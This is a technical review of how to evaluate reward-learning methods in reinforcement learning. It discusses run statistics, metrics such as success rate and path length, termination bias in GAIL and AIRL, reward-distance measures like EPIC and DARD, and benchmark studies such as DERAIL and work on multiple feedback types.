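Agarwal and colleagues recommend the *interquartile mean* for combining scores across tasks. It drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest, so a few extreme results can't dominate. But on a single task, it can hide the failures we want to know about. If 17 of 20 cart-pole agents balance for 500 steps and three drop the pole after 20, the mean is 428 but the interquartile mean is 500. A study of reliability should report both means, and preferably show every run.

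If we train five agents and test each on 100 episodes, we have five results about the training method, not 500, because each agent's average is one result. Treating every episode as a separate result could make the standard error too small by a factor of up to 10, the square root of 100. The example in imitation's *Preference Comparisons* reports a mean and standard error over ten test episodes of a single trained agent. That standard error shows how precisely we have measured that agent, but not how another would turn out if we trained again.

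Each run should also get new teaching data. If all 20 AIRL runs use the same 20 demonstrations, the spread in their results won't include the variation due to which demonstrations happened to be recorded. Runs that learn from comparisons would include this kind of variation automatically, because each agent produces its own clips.

The experimenter should decide before training which policy to score, usually the last one. Some studies report the best score reached at any point in training, which gives an unstable method many chances to get a high score. In Agarwal and colleagues' tests on Atari games, switching between a rule like this and the final score changed the results by more than the actual difference between the methods.

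### A model: six imitation methods on equal terms

Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank followed much of this protocol, although they compared only imitation methods and included none that learned from comparisons. They rebuilt six methods, including GAIL, on the same training algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), and added behavioral cloning as a baseline. Each method received 5, 10 or 25 demonstrations in four simulated robot tasks. For each number of demonstrations, they ran 30 tuning trials per method to find settings that raised its lowest score across the tasks. They then trained each method with its best settings on ten seeds and reported interquartile means with bootstrap intervals.

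GAIL did well at every number of demonstrations tested, but AdRIL, a simpler method, needed more of them. AdRIL gives a fixed positive reward for the expert's actions and a negative one for the agent's older behaviour. On the ant task, it scored 116 with ten demonstrations, compared with 2,179 for cloning, but with 25 it scored 5,246, compared with 4,698 for cloning.

Three of the other methods never worked properly. SAC learns from stored experience, including that of earlier policies, whereas the original versions of these three used only fresh experience. The originals had worked in an earlier version of the researchers' code, so the researchers suspected that the switch to SAC caused the failure. Giving every method the same algorithm therefore biases the comparison if the algorithm suits only some of them. A comparison of AIRL with interactive feedback would be more convincing if it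 gave the same ranking with both PPO and SAC.

The failed methods also show why step 8 requires the true reward. Their learned rewards rose during training, as they would in a successful run, but the agents learned little.

Giving each method thirty tuning trials did not remove every advantage. The methods had between 7 and 18 settings to tune, so thirty trials covered the possible settings more thoroughly for some methods than for others. GAIL also benefited from years of earlier work on which settings to try, including Orsini and colleagues' large study. The tuning also used the true reward, which would not be available in a real application. This is acceptable in a comparison as long as both learners get the same help, but the scores are better than a practitioner should expect.

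### Software for running the comparison

The imitation library covers most of the protocol. Gleave and colleagues designed it so that an experimenter can change the reward network or the training algorithm without rewriting the rest. It includes AIRL, GAIL, behavioral cloning, and the comparison method from Christiano and colleagues. It can also record demonstrations from a trained policy and has a built-in simulated judge. A companion package, seals, provides fixed-length versions of common robot tasks.

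The benchmark that Gleave and colleagues published for imitation covers GAIL, AIRL, cloning and a fourth method on five tasks with five seeds each, but it has no results for the comparison learner. imitation's *Release Notes* (2023) list tuned settings and further benchmark results with version 1.0.0. Before a real experiment, it would still be sensible to give the comparison learner a very large number of error-free answers and check that it performs nearly as well as the agent with the true reward. If it doesn't, the problem is in the code or the settings, not the amount of teaching. The tutorial settings are unsuitable for this check because imitation's example trains for 5,000 steps and includes a note that good performance takes 1,000,000.

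Development of *imitation* has nearly stopped. As of September 2025, the latest release recorded by Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, was version 1.0.1, from January of that year. The site's *imitation* page listed 95 open issues and no merged code contributions in the previous twelve months. Stable-Baselines3, which supplies *imitation*'s training algorithms, was still receiving updates in Ecosyste.ms' record from May 2026, so the two libraries may become incompatible. Anyone who uses *imitation* should record the exact version of both and use those versions for every run.

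## What reward, episode length and success rate measure

The training curve of an agent with a learned reward usually shows its return on that reward. Agents can be compared by return only if it is computed with the true reward, because a learned reward has no fixed scale and changes during training. The same behaviour can earn 200 at one point and 50 an hour later.

Even this return can hide differences in behavior, because it combines everything the designer cares about into one number. Suppose a delivery robot gets 10 points for arriving and loses 1 point for each bump. An average return of 7 could mean that it always arrives after three bumps, or that it never bumps into anything but gets stuck 30% of the time.

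The discount also causes confusion, because algorithms usually train on a discounted return while papers often report the undiscounted one. If a reward is fitted to a teacher's comparisons and the policy is then trained with a different discount from the teacher's, the best policy may not be the one the teacher had in mind. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that nobody can observe the teacher's discount, and that people don't generally discount at a constant rate. The paper suggests using the teacher's discount both to fit the reward and to train the policy, but calls this advice speculative.

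### Success rate and episode length

The success rate is the share of test episodes in which the agent completes the task within the time limit. It is easy to understand and doesn't depend on the scale of any reward, but it doesn't measure how the agent completes the task or how quickly. A robot arm that puts a cup down gently scores the same as one that knocks over two other cups before putting it down. Near misses count as failures, so the success rate can stay at zero while an agent is improving.

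Whether a longer episode is better depends on the task. In ordinary cart-pole, where each step earns +1, a longer episode is better. When the task is to reach a goal, a shorter episode is better only if it ends at the goal, because a robot that always crashes at step 10 also has very short episodes. If all episodes have a fixed length, the experimenter has to record when the agent first reached the goal or failed.

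Average length can also hide large differences. Suppose two agents have 500 steps to reach a goal, and every failed episode runs to the limit. Agent A succeeds in 90% of episodes and takes 200 steps when it does. Agent B succeeds in 70% and takes 120 steps. Their average lengths are nearly equal:

A: 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 500 = 230

B: 0.7 × 120 + 0.3 × 500 = 234

Other metrics separate the agents, but they disagree about which is better.

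| Metric | Agent A | Agent B | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 70% | A |
| Average episode length | 230 | 234 | Almost equal |
| Steps per success | 256 | 334 | A |
| Length of successful episodes | 200 | 120 | B |
| Success weighted by path length | 0.45 | 0.58 | B |
| Discounted return (+1 at the goal, γ = 0.99) | 0.12 | 0.21 | B |

*Steps per success* is the average length divided by the success rate. It suits a robot that can retry immediately after a failure, and when only the total time matters. But it depends on the time limit. With a limit of 250 steps, failures would waste less time, and the two agents would need about 228 and 227 steps per success.

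The length of successful episodes measures how quickly an agent completes the task when it succeeds. An agent that succeeds only from easy starting positions can seem faster than it is, so a fairer comparison uses only the starting positions from which both agents succeeded.

*Success weighted by path length* combines the two. Each failed episode scores 0, and each successful one scores

shortest possible path / max(path taken, shortest possible path)

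The metric is the average over all episodes. The table measures paths in steps and assumes that the shortest path takes 100, so A scores 0.9 × 100/200 = 0.45. Under this metric, taking twice as long as necessary lowers the score as much as failing half the time. That weighting may be reasonable for a vacuum cleaner, but not for a robot that carries glass. Reporting the success rate and the length of successful episodes separately lets readers decide how much a failure should count.

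### How fast an agent learns

All these metrics describe a finished agent. To measure learning speed, researchers often report how many practice steps an agent needs to reach a threshold score, or the area under its learning curve. Dividing that area by the length of training gives the average score during training.

Suppose one method climbs steadily to a normalized score of 0.8 in 200,000 steps and stays there, while a slower method climbs steadily to 1.0 over a million steps. The fast method reaches a threshold of 0.5 after 125,000 steps, and the slow one after 500,000. If the threshold is 0.9, the slow method needs 900,000 steps and the fast one never reaches it. Over the million steps, the fast method has the higher average score, 0.72 against 0.50. If both agents kept their final scores until step 5 million, the fast method would average 0.78 and the slow one 0.90.

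The experimenter should therefore choose the threshold and the length of training before seeing the results. The results should also include runs that never reach the threshold, because leaving them out makes an unreliable method look fast. A noisy curve can cross the threshold by luck, so it is safer to require a score above it in several tests in a row. To compare teaching methods, the experimenter can do the same calculations with minutes of teaching instead of practice steps.

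### How a constant reward can decide when an episode ends

Learned rewards can also affect episode length in a way that has nothing to do with the task. Suppose every step earns the same learned reward c, and everything after the end of the episode counts as zero. The return of an episode of T steps is then

return = c + γc + … + γᵀ⁻¹c = c(1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ)

Without a discount, a constant reward of c per step gives an episode of T steps a return of cT. This causes *termination bias*, in which the agent learns to prolong episodes if c is positive, because longer ones have a higher return, and to end them as soon as possible if c is negative.

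A small constant added to every step can outweigh an otherwise correct reward. Suppose reaching a goal earns 10 points and takes 20 steps, and the time limit is 500 steps. If the learned reward adds c to every step, going to the goal earns 10 + 20c, while wandering until the limit earns 500c. Wandering earns more when c is greater than 10/480, or about 0.021. A negative error can also make the worse behavior score higher. In cart-pole, if the learned reward is −0.5 per step instead of +1, balancing for 500 steps earns −250, while dropping the pole at step 10 earns −5.

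In adversarial imitation, the sign can come from the formula that turns D, the classifier's probability of expert behaviour, into a reward.

| Formula | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 | Possible signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL, −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | Positive only |
| GAIL variant, log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | Negative only |
| AIRL, log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | Both |

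*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed how the positive formula can make an agent avoid its goal. In its example, the expert walks from a first state to a second and then to the goal, while an agent returns once to the first state before finishing. The best possible classifier gives the step back a reward of 0, because the expert never takes it, but the agent then collects the reward for the first step twice. With a discount of 0.99, the detour has a return of about 2.44 and the expert's route only 1.78, so the reward encourages the agent to keep looping.

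The same formula can raise a method's score when the task rewards survival. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged hopper with a classifier that always output 0.5, so the agent received +0.69 for every step and used no demonstrations. It still reached about a third of the expert's return and beat behavioural cloning. On a task like this, a good score for GAIL is weak evidence that its classifier learned anything about the expert. Training one agent on a constant reward of +1 and another on −1 would show how much of the score comes from the reward's sign alone.

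AIRL's reward can be positive or negative, but it tends to be negative early in training, when the classifier easily recognizes the agent's clumsy behaviour. Kostrikov and colleagues observed that agents then often learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

### Praise and comparisons

Human ratings are often biased towards positive values. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, looked at 46 people who had trained TAMER agents to play Tetris or to drive a car up a hill. In total, 45 of them gave more praise than criticism, and the other gave equal amounts. Even trainers whose Tetris agents could hardly clear a line gave more praise than criticism. If an agent's return is the sum of these ratings, it can get a higher return by going round in circles than by reaching the goal. Knox and Stone call this the *positive circuits* problem.

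Knox and Stone tested this in the hill task, using reward models fitted to the ratings of 19 trainers. TAMER normally uses a discount factor of 0, so its agent chooses actions based only on the next rating. When they raised the discount factor to 1, the agents failed to reach the top within the 400-step limit under all 19 models, which is the worst possible performance. Yet for every model, the predicted human reward per episode was higher than with a discount factor of 0.

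The trainers had given those ratings to agents that considered only the next rating, so they might have rated a more far-sighted agent differently. In a second experiment, 42 online participants trained agents in a small grid world, with each agent's discount factor already in effect during training. The success rate still fell as the discount factor rose, and 35 of the 42 resulting reward models contained at least one loop with positive total reward.

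Comparisons avoid the bias towards praise, but they can't determine c when the clips are equally long. The program then sets c arbitrarily, perhaps by shifting the average reward to zero. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) notes that in tasks with episodes of varying length, this choice can determine whether ending an episode is desirable.

### Removing the bias

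Fixed-length episodes are the simplest remedy, because a constant added to the reward at each step then changes every return by the same amount. The environment has to keep running after the agent reaches the goal or fails, which is easy in a simulator but may be awkward on a real robot. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* suggests that researchers may fix episode lengths partly because comparison learners do poorly when lengths vary.

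Another remedy is to represent the end of an episode explicitly with an *absorbing state*, which the agent enters after the last real step and can never leave. Comparison learners can fix the reward there at zero. If one clip reaches the goal after 30 steps and spends the other 20 in the absorbing state, its total includes 30c, while that of an ordinary 50-step clip includes 50c. The totals now differ by 20c, so the teacher's answer gives information about c.

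Kostrikov and colleagues instead let the classifier learn a reward for the absorbing state. They add this state to both the expert's and the agent's records, with an extra input to mark it. If the expert finishes quickly, the absorbing state is typical of the expert and gets a high reward. If the expert avoids falling, the state gets a low reward. They tested this on two simulated robot-arm tasks that had to be finished quickly, using 600 demonstrations that people recorded in virtual reality. GAIL's positive formula failed completely without the change, but with it the agent quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

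When an episode ends only because it has reached a time limit, such as 500 steps, the training algorithm should add the estimated value of continuing from the last state. Counting that value as zero would teach the agent that a good state is worthless just because time ran out there.

*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) removed the end of the episode altogether. Reaching the goal took the agent back to the start, where it could go on earning reward. Agents in the paper's grid world then did about equally well with any discount factor from 0 to 0.99. Those trained with a discount factor of 0.99 coped best when an obstacle blocked their usual route, with 9 of 19 finding another way to the goal. None of those trained with a discount factor below 0.9 did. The bias towards praise still caused trouble for a learner that mostly updated its estimates for nearby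 states. That learner took a median of 250 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 70 for one that updated all states equally.

Whether a given piece of software has the problem is easy to check, since some of DERAIL's small diagnostic tasks test for it directly.

### Comparing reward functions directly

The metrics so far all score a policy. A bad score may come from errors in the learned reward or from poor training on it, and a policy may score well even if the reward has errors. Suppose a person prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent will go to A, as the person wants. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent will go to C, the person's last choice.

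Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, therefore proposed measuring the distance between two reward functions without training a policy. Their measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), has to ignore differences that don't affect the best policy, such as scale and potential shaping. It first puts each reward into a standard form:

standard R(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

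Capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions, and E is the average over them. If a shaping term adds γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward, the average of γR(s′, A, S′) contains −γh(s′) and the average of −R(s, A, S′) contains +h(s), so both parts cancel. The last term removes any constant. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard rewards over a sample of steps:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

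The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

A simpler method is to correlate the two rewards' returns over whole episodes. Gleave and colleagues found that this can make equivalent rewards appear different when episodes start from random states, because shaping then adds a different amount to each episode's return. In one simple task, the method gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards, while EPIC gave almost zero.

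They then tested learned rewards in a simulated maze. A program with access to the true reward provided all the teaching data. For each reward, the table gives its distance from the true reward, measured on steps from a random policy, and the true return of new policies trained on it. The last column is for a maze with its wall in a different place.

| Source of the reward | EPIC distance | Return, same maze | Return, moved wall |
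|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fit to true reward values | 0.04 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

EPIC correctly predicted which rewards would train good policies. The original AIRL policies, trained alongside the changing reward, had done well, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, but their rewards were nearly useless for training a new agent. Testing only the original policies would have missed this. Fu and colleagues, by contrast, successfully reused a state-only AIRL reward in this kind of maze, so reuse may depend heavily on the details of training.

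EPIC can only detect errors in the steps it samples. Gleave and colleagues built a "mirage" reward that matched the true one except for a large false reward in a remote part of the maze. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was only 0.00005 on the expert's steps and 0.017 on random steps, but a mixture of the two exposed the error, with a distance of 0.40. Agents trained on the mirage reward did as badly as those trained on AIRL's rewards.

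EPIC is also designed to ignore constants added to the reward. In the 500-step example above, adding 0.03 to the reward at every step would make the agent wander instead of going to the goal, but the EPIC distance between the original and modified rewards would be zero. A low EPIC distance therefore can't rule out termination bias unless the sample includes absorbing states and their rewards.

Another problem is that EPIC combines states at random, which produces impossible steps such as a robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward has never seen such steps, so its values for them are arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, address this with DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance). It uses a model of the environment to draw next states that could plausibly follow from the current one. In a simulated arm task, the two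 measures ranked a pair of learned rewards differently:

| Source of the reward | EPIC distance | DARD distance | Return of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to reward values | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

Unlike EPIC, DARD ranks the two rewards correctly. But a DARD gap of only 0.014 corresponds to a loss of 60% of the return, so the distance is a poor guide to how much worse the second reward is. DARD also needs an accurate model of the environment and assumes the physics will stay the same. Wulfe and colleagues found it unsuitable when all possible next steps earn nearly the same reward, as often happens in robotics with short time steps and a smooth reward. Small errors in the learned reward then dominate the comparison.

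The theoretical guarantees are limited too. Gleave and colleagues proved an upper bound on the return an agent can lose by training on the wrong reward, and this bound shrinks to zero as the EPIC distance does. But with a discount of 0.99, the bound is at least 1,600 times the distance for a reward of typical size 1, so a distance of 0.01 allows a loss of 16. *STARC* (2023) proves that for any measure built like EPIC, there are environments where a small distance can go with a loss that is large relative to the range of possible returns, so no such measure is *sound*.

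Both measures need another reward to compare the learned one with, and the true reward is usually unknown outside a benchmark. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods, since agreement makes them more likely to be right. Agreement is weaker evidence if the methods learned from the same mistaken teacher. Reward distances are best used alongside the true return of a newly trained policy, especially because a more accurate reward doesn't always produce a better agent.

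### Two robot studies

*Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025) shows why measures of a path need to account for success. A simulated robot arm had to pick up a can and move it past obstacles. One agent learned from a sparse reward for success with penalties for collisions, another from a detailed hand-written reward, and a third from the sparse reward plus feedback decoded from brain recordings. The recordings came from 12 people who had watched a robot make mistakes in an earlier experiment, so nobody judged these agents live. The table gives the averages for the last third of training.

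| Training reward | Success rate | Path efficiency | Path deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0% | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Detailed | 54% | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Sparse plus brain feedback | 39% | 0.59 | 0.45 |

Path efficiency is the length of the ideal path divided by the length of the path taken. The sparse agent scored slightly higher on this measure than the feedback agent, even though it never completed the task. An arm that stops halfway can have a short path. Success weighted by path length would have given the sparse agent zero.

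Much of Kim's reporting is good. Kim scored all three agents on the same reward, ran each condition with five random seeds, and included standard deviations in the table. The feedback agent's success rate has a standard deviation of 39 percentage points, as large as its average, so its results varied widely. The scoring reward also included closeness to an expert path, which the agent with the detailed reward had been trained to follow. This gives that agent an offsetting advantage in reward, though not in success rate.

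In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated off-road vehicle to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They fitted a reward to 350 human comparisons of stored clips and added it to the task reward. Some versions also learned from the reasons people gave for their choices, and some used *regularization*, which penalizes large or rapidly changing rewards. The table shows results with the larger of two weights on the human reward. The last column is based on the judgments of three people who compared pairs of paths without knowing which agent had produced them.

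| Reward fitted to | Success rate | Obstacle clearance | Path length | Preferred by raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 65.0% | 1.78 | 11.72 | 23.1% |
| Comparisons and reasons | 68.3% | 2.01 | 11.65 | 66.6% |
| Comparisons, regularized | 81.7% | 2.05 | 12.04 | 81.8% |
| Comparisons and reasons, regularized | 73.3% | 2.18 | 11.20 | 80.0% |

The regularized version without reasons succeeded most often, while the one with reasons kept furthest from obstacles and took the shortest paths. A single metric would not have shown this trade-off. The blind ratings are also valuable because they measure how the agents drove, which the success rate does not capture.

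Nayak and colleagues mention "multiple policy seeds" without giving the number, and they announce a combined reward score that their results table leaves out. They also don't say whether the path lengths include failed attempts. If they do, an agent that crashes early could look efficient. Episode lengths aren't reported either, so readers can't tell whether the vehicles that kept further from obstacles also drove more slowly.

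## Results with simulated teachers

A simulated teacher can answer thousands of questions in seconds, so most direct tests of demonstrations against comparisons use one. *DERAIL*, which Pedro Freire, Adam Gleave, Sam Toyer and Stuart Russell published in 2020, is the oldest such test discussed here. Its tasks are so small that a failure usually has an obvious cause.

Freire and colleagues compared five learners that used demonstrations (behavioural cloning, GAIL, AIRL and two forms of maximum-entropy IRL) with a version of Christiano and colleagues' method, which learns from comparisons. A simulated teacher made the comparisons using the true reward. Freire and colleagues trained each learner for 500,000 steps on each task, with 15 seeds, and reported normalized returns.

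Freire and colleagues did not match the amounts of teaching. Each demonstration learner received as many steps of optimal demonstrations as it took in training, or 50,000 recorded episodes in a ten-step task. They don't state how many comparisons the other learner received, and they left most settings at their defaults. The study is therefore stronger evidence of what each approach can't do than of which approach is better.

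### A reward the agent has to find first

In a task called Branching, the agent passes ten forks with two choices at each. Any wrong turn leads to a dead end, and the agent earns a reward only if it completes the correct route. The demonstration learners mostly did well because the demonstrations show the route. The comparison learner had lower returns because it often failed to find the goal reliably enough to learn the reward.

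An agent that turns at random completes the route on average once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts. If the teacher compares two such attempts, the chance that at least one reaches the goal is about 1 in 512. In every other pair, both attempts have a return of zero, so the teacher's answer gives no information about the goal. Out of 1,400 comparisons, fewer than three would be informative.

Training on the learned reward can make the problem worse. Suppose the agent reaches, by chance, an excellent state that the teacher has never seen. The reward network's value for this state is arbitrary, and probably lower than its value for a mediocre state that the teacher has praised. Training then steers the agent away from the excellent state, so that state rarely appears in later clips and the teacher can't correct the mistake.

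Freire and colleagues found signs of this in another task, NoisyObs, where the agent must reach the centre of a grid while ignoring random numbers mixed into its input. They varied the amount of noise and trained the comparison learner with 24 seeds for 3 million steps. Its average return was higher with 50 random numbers than with 5 or 500. Their explanation is that some noise keeps the agent's behaviour varied, which gives the teacher more to compare, while too much hides the true reward.

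They then tried three ways to make the clips more varied:

- *Slower policy learning* keeps the agent's behaviour random for longer. It helped only modestly in Branching.
- *An exploration bonus* rewards the agent for states and actions that are rare in the teacher's clips. It helped in Branching but did badly on two tasks with large state spaces, probably because the agent explored too much.
- *Random actions in the clips* means that the agent acts at random 10% of the time while it records behaviour for the teacher. This gave the most stable results, with returns similar to or well above the original learner's on every task.

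Even 10% random actions can help an agent that has learned the first nine forks but always takes the wrong turn at the tenth. Without random actions, it never reaches the goal. With them, it turns the right way at each of the first nine forks 95% of the time and at the last one 5% of the time, so it completes the route in 0.95⁹ × 0.05 ≈ 3% of its attempts. The teacher would then see the goal in about one clip in 32. Random actions are less useful to an agent that hasn't yet learned the earlier forks.

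### Starting where the expert never went

InitShift gives the opposite result. The task is a tree with two levels of forks and four endpoints, worth +1, −1, −1 and +2 from left to right. The expert starts at the root and goes right twice to collect the +2. The learner starts one level down, on the left branch, where it can reach only the +1 or the −1.

The demonstrations never include this branch, so adding more of them cannot reveal which endpoint is better. IRL methods whose reward depended only on the state did about as well as random choice. Methods whose reward also depended on the action did worse than random. The expert had only turned right, so these methods learned to reward turning right, which leads to the −1 from the learner's starting point.

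Only the comparison learner succeeded, and the task was trivial for it. It tried both endpoints, and the teacher said which was better. But a single demonstration from the learner's own starting point would also have solved the problem. Timing partly explains the result, since the comparison learner's teacher, unlike the demonstrator, was still available when the agent reached the left branch.

### One algorithm, opposite failures

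The EarlyTerm tasks test for termination bias. In both versions, the agent can move back and forth between two states for ten steps or leave early. In EarlyTerm+ every step earns +1, so the agent should stay, and in EarlyTerm− every step earns −1, so it should leave as soon as possible.

Freire and colleagues ran three implementations of GAIL on these tasks. Two of them, from the imitation and Stable Baselines libraries, matched the expert in EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random in EarlyTerm−. The third, from Justin Fu's code, succeeded in EarlyTerm− and failed in EarlyTerm+. The rewards in the first two were biased towards positive values, and the reward in Fu's was biased towards negative values. A researcher who tested only one implementation on one of these tasks could have concluded either that GAIL works very well or that it doesn't work.

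The comparison learner matched the expert in some runs and did no better than random in others. Comparisons of equally long clips can't reveal a constant reward, so the reward network kept its random starting values, which sometimes happened to have the right sign.

The implementations also performed differently on tasks where early endings had no effect. On Parabola, where the agent has to trace a curve, the imitation library's version of AIRL performed almost as well as the expert, while Fu's did worse than random. The table summarizes the tasks that tested more general abilities.

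| Task | Learners from demonstrations | Learner from comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| NoisyObs: ignore random inputs | Cloning nearly optimal, GAIL dependent on implementation | Large differences between runs |
| LargestSum: say which half of 50 numbers has the larger sum | Cloning matched the expert, most others fell short | Fell short, but improved with more exploration |
| Parabola: trace a curve | Good except for cloning and one implementation each of GAIL and AIRL | Good |
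| Sort: put four numbers in order | Cloning earned nothing, most others were reasonable | Highest score of any learner, with a state-only reward |

The two maximum-entropy methods performed differently on RiskyPath, where the agent can take a safe route to a reward of 1 or a shortcut with an even chance of a reward of 1 or −100. The original 2008 method did badly because it assumes that the expert can choose a complete path, including the shortcut's lucky outcome. Maximum causal entropy IRL, Ziebart's 2010 revision, assumes that the expert controls only the actions, and it did well.

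imitation's AIRL with a state-action reward had high returns on most tasks and varied less between seeds than most other learners. The comparison learner had a reasonable average return, but some of its runs matched the expert while others barely beat random behaviour. This is some evidence that demonstrations train agents more reliably than comparisons do, although the code dates from 2020 and the learners had an almost unlimited supply of perfect demonstrations.

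### Six kinds of feedback in larger environments

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues ran a larger test in ten environments in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025). Six environments have simulated robots that must walk, run, hop or swim, one has a robot arm, and three are driving tasks. For each environment, the team trained expert agents on the true reward and saved copies of them at 20 stages of training. They cut these copies' behaviour into segments of up to 50 steps and generated 10,000 items of each kind of feedback.

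| Feedback | One item | How the program fits the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a segment | Predicts the score |
| Comparison | The better of two segments | Bradley–Terry model |
| Demonstration | A segment by an expert | Bradley–Terry model, with the expert preferred to random behaviour |
| Correction | An expert's improvement on a segment | Bradley–Terry model, with the improvement preferred to the original |
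| Description | The average true reward of a group of similar states and actions | Predicts the reward |
| Descriptive preference | The better of two such groups | Bradley–Terry model |

The program fitted each reward before the agent began training and then left it unchanged. New agents trained on these rewards with the same algorithms and settings as the experts. The team repeated this with five sets of feedback and five seeds.

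Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best agents. Demonstrations did best in Swimmer, and other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments. Metz and colleagues conclude that comparisons, the standard choice, have no general advantage.

It is not surprising that descriptions worked well, because they nearly reveal the true reward function. Each one gives the program the average true reward for a small region of the environment, and 10,000 of them cover most of what the agents encountered. A person would have to assign a numerical value to a particular set of joint angles and motor commands, and researchers began learning rewards because this kind of task is difficult. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting such feedback from people would be hard.

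Their appendix lists the returns of the five experts trained in each robot environment, which give a scale for the results.

| Environment | Mean expert return | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,186 | 4,908 to 5,550 |
| Walker2d | 4,353 | 3,098 to 5,860 |
| Swimmer | 330 | 295 to 359 |
| Ant | 4,030 | 3,602 to 4,306 |
| Hopper | 3,294 | 3,192 to 3,557 |
| Humanoid | 5,818 | 5,404 to 6,255 |

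Agents with learned rewards matched the experts in three of the ten environments, at least with some kinds of feedback. In Swimmer and Ant, they did much worse than agents trained on the true reward.

Even the experts' returns depended heavily on luck. In Walker2d, the best expert's return was almost twice the worst's, although all five trained on the true reward with the same settings. The usual 95% confidence interval for their mean return is 4,353 ± 1,371. If agents trained on learned rewards vary as much, five runs can't establish that one kind of feedback is 20% better than another in this environment.

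### What this test says about IRL

Metz and colleagues include demonstrations in their study, but they don't test standard IRL. Their program compares the expert only with random behaviour, and only once, whereas standard IRL keeps comparing the expert with the current policy.

For example, a reward function that rewards a running robot for any forward movement might rank every expert segment above every random one, and so fit the data perfectly. An agent trained on it could learn to shuffle forwards and stop improving. AIRL's classifier would then distinguish the expert's running from the agent's shuffling, and the reward would change. Metz and colleagues tried using weaker agents' behaviour in place of random behaviour, but it worked less well.

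Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, built a learner closer to the usual IRL loop. It also fits demonstrations with a preference model, but it ranks them above the agent's own behaviour and refits the reward as that behaviour changes. Trained only on simulated demonstrations, with 16 seeds, it generally beat a neural-network version of maximum-entropy IRL and an adversarial method, and at worst matched them. Treating demonstrations as preferences therefore doesn't seem to be a weakness in itself.

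In another respect, the experiments by Metz and colleagues favored demonstrations. Their experts took over from states that weaker agents had reached, so many recordings show how to recover from a bad position, which ordinary demonstrations seldom do. This method works in a simulator, which can restart from any saved state, but it would be hard to put a real robot back into the middle of a fall.

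The comparisons weren't interactive either, because the teacher judged stored segments before training. Since both kinds of teaching came before training, the study tests demonstrations against judgments more cleanly than one that compares ordinary IRL with live feedback. But the comparison learner couldn't benefit from its main advantage, a teacher who sees the agent's new mistakes.

### Accurate rewards and good agents

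Metz and colleagues also measured how closely each learned reward correlated with the true one on separate recordings. In the robot environments, most kinds of feedback gave high correlations, while demonstrations and corrections gave lower ones. But the correlation poorly predicted how well an agent would perform. In Humanoid, agents came close to the experts even though the learned rewards, particularly those from demonstrations, correlated weakly with the true one. In Ant, agents performed badly despite a high correlation.

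Potential shaping may explain part of the Humanoid result, because plain correlation, unlike EPIC, counts it as an error. The Ant result could instead occur because an agent in training can reach states missing from the recordings, where an otherwise accurate reward may be badly wrong.

### Adding noise to the feedback

Perfect answers are unrealistic, so Metz and colleagues repeated the experiment with errors of increasing size. They added random noise to the ratings and to the average rewards in the descriptions. For comparisons, they added noise to the segments' returns and reversed the answer if this changed which segment had the higher return, so most mistakes involved segments with similar returns. For demonstrations, they added noise to the recorded states and actions.

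More noise generally reduced the correlation with the true reward. The correlation fell most for ratings and comparisons and was more stable for descriptions. It fell less for demonstrations, but it had started lower.

The agents performed better than these correlations would suggest. Their returns often held up even when the reward had become much less accurate, though Swimmer was more sensitive than Hopper or HalfCheetah. Moderate noise sometimes improved performance, especially with corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that the noise stops the reward network from giving too much weight to tiny differences between similar segments. These tests used only three seeds per noise level, so some of the improvements may be due to chance.

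The noise in the demonstrations also differs from human error. A person who steers badly goes off course, and the rest of the recording shows the consequences. Noise added afterwards distorts each recorded step but leaves the robot on the expert's path. The reward only has to separate this path from random behaviour, so it isn't surprising that demonstrations seemed robust. We can't tell from this test whether IRL would tolerate a clumsy demonstrator better than a comparison learner would tolerate a careless judge.

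### A newer test with Bayesian IRL

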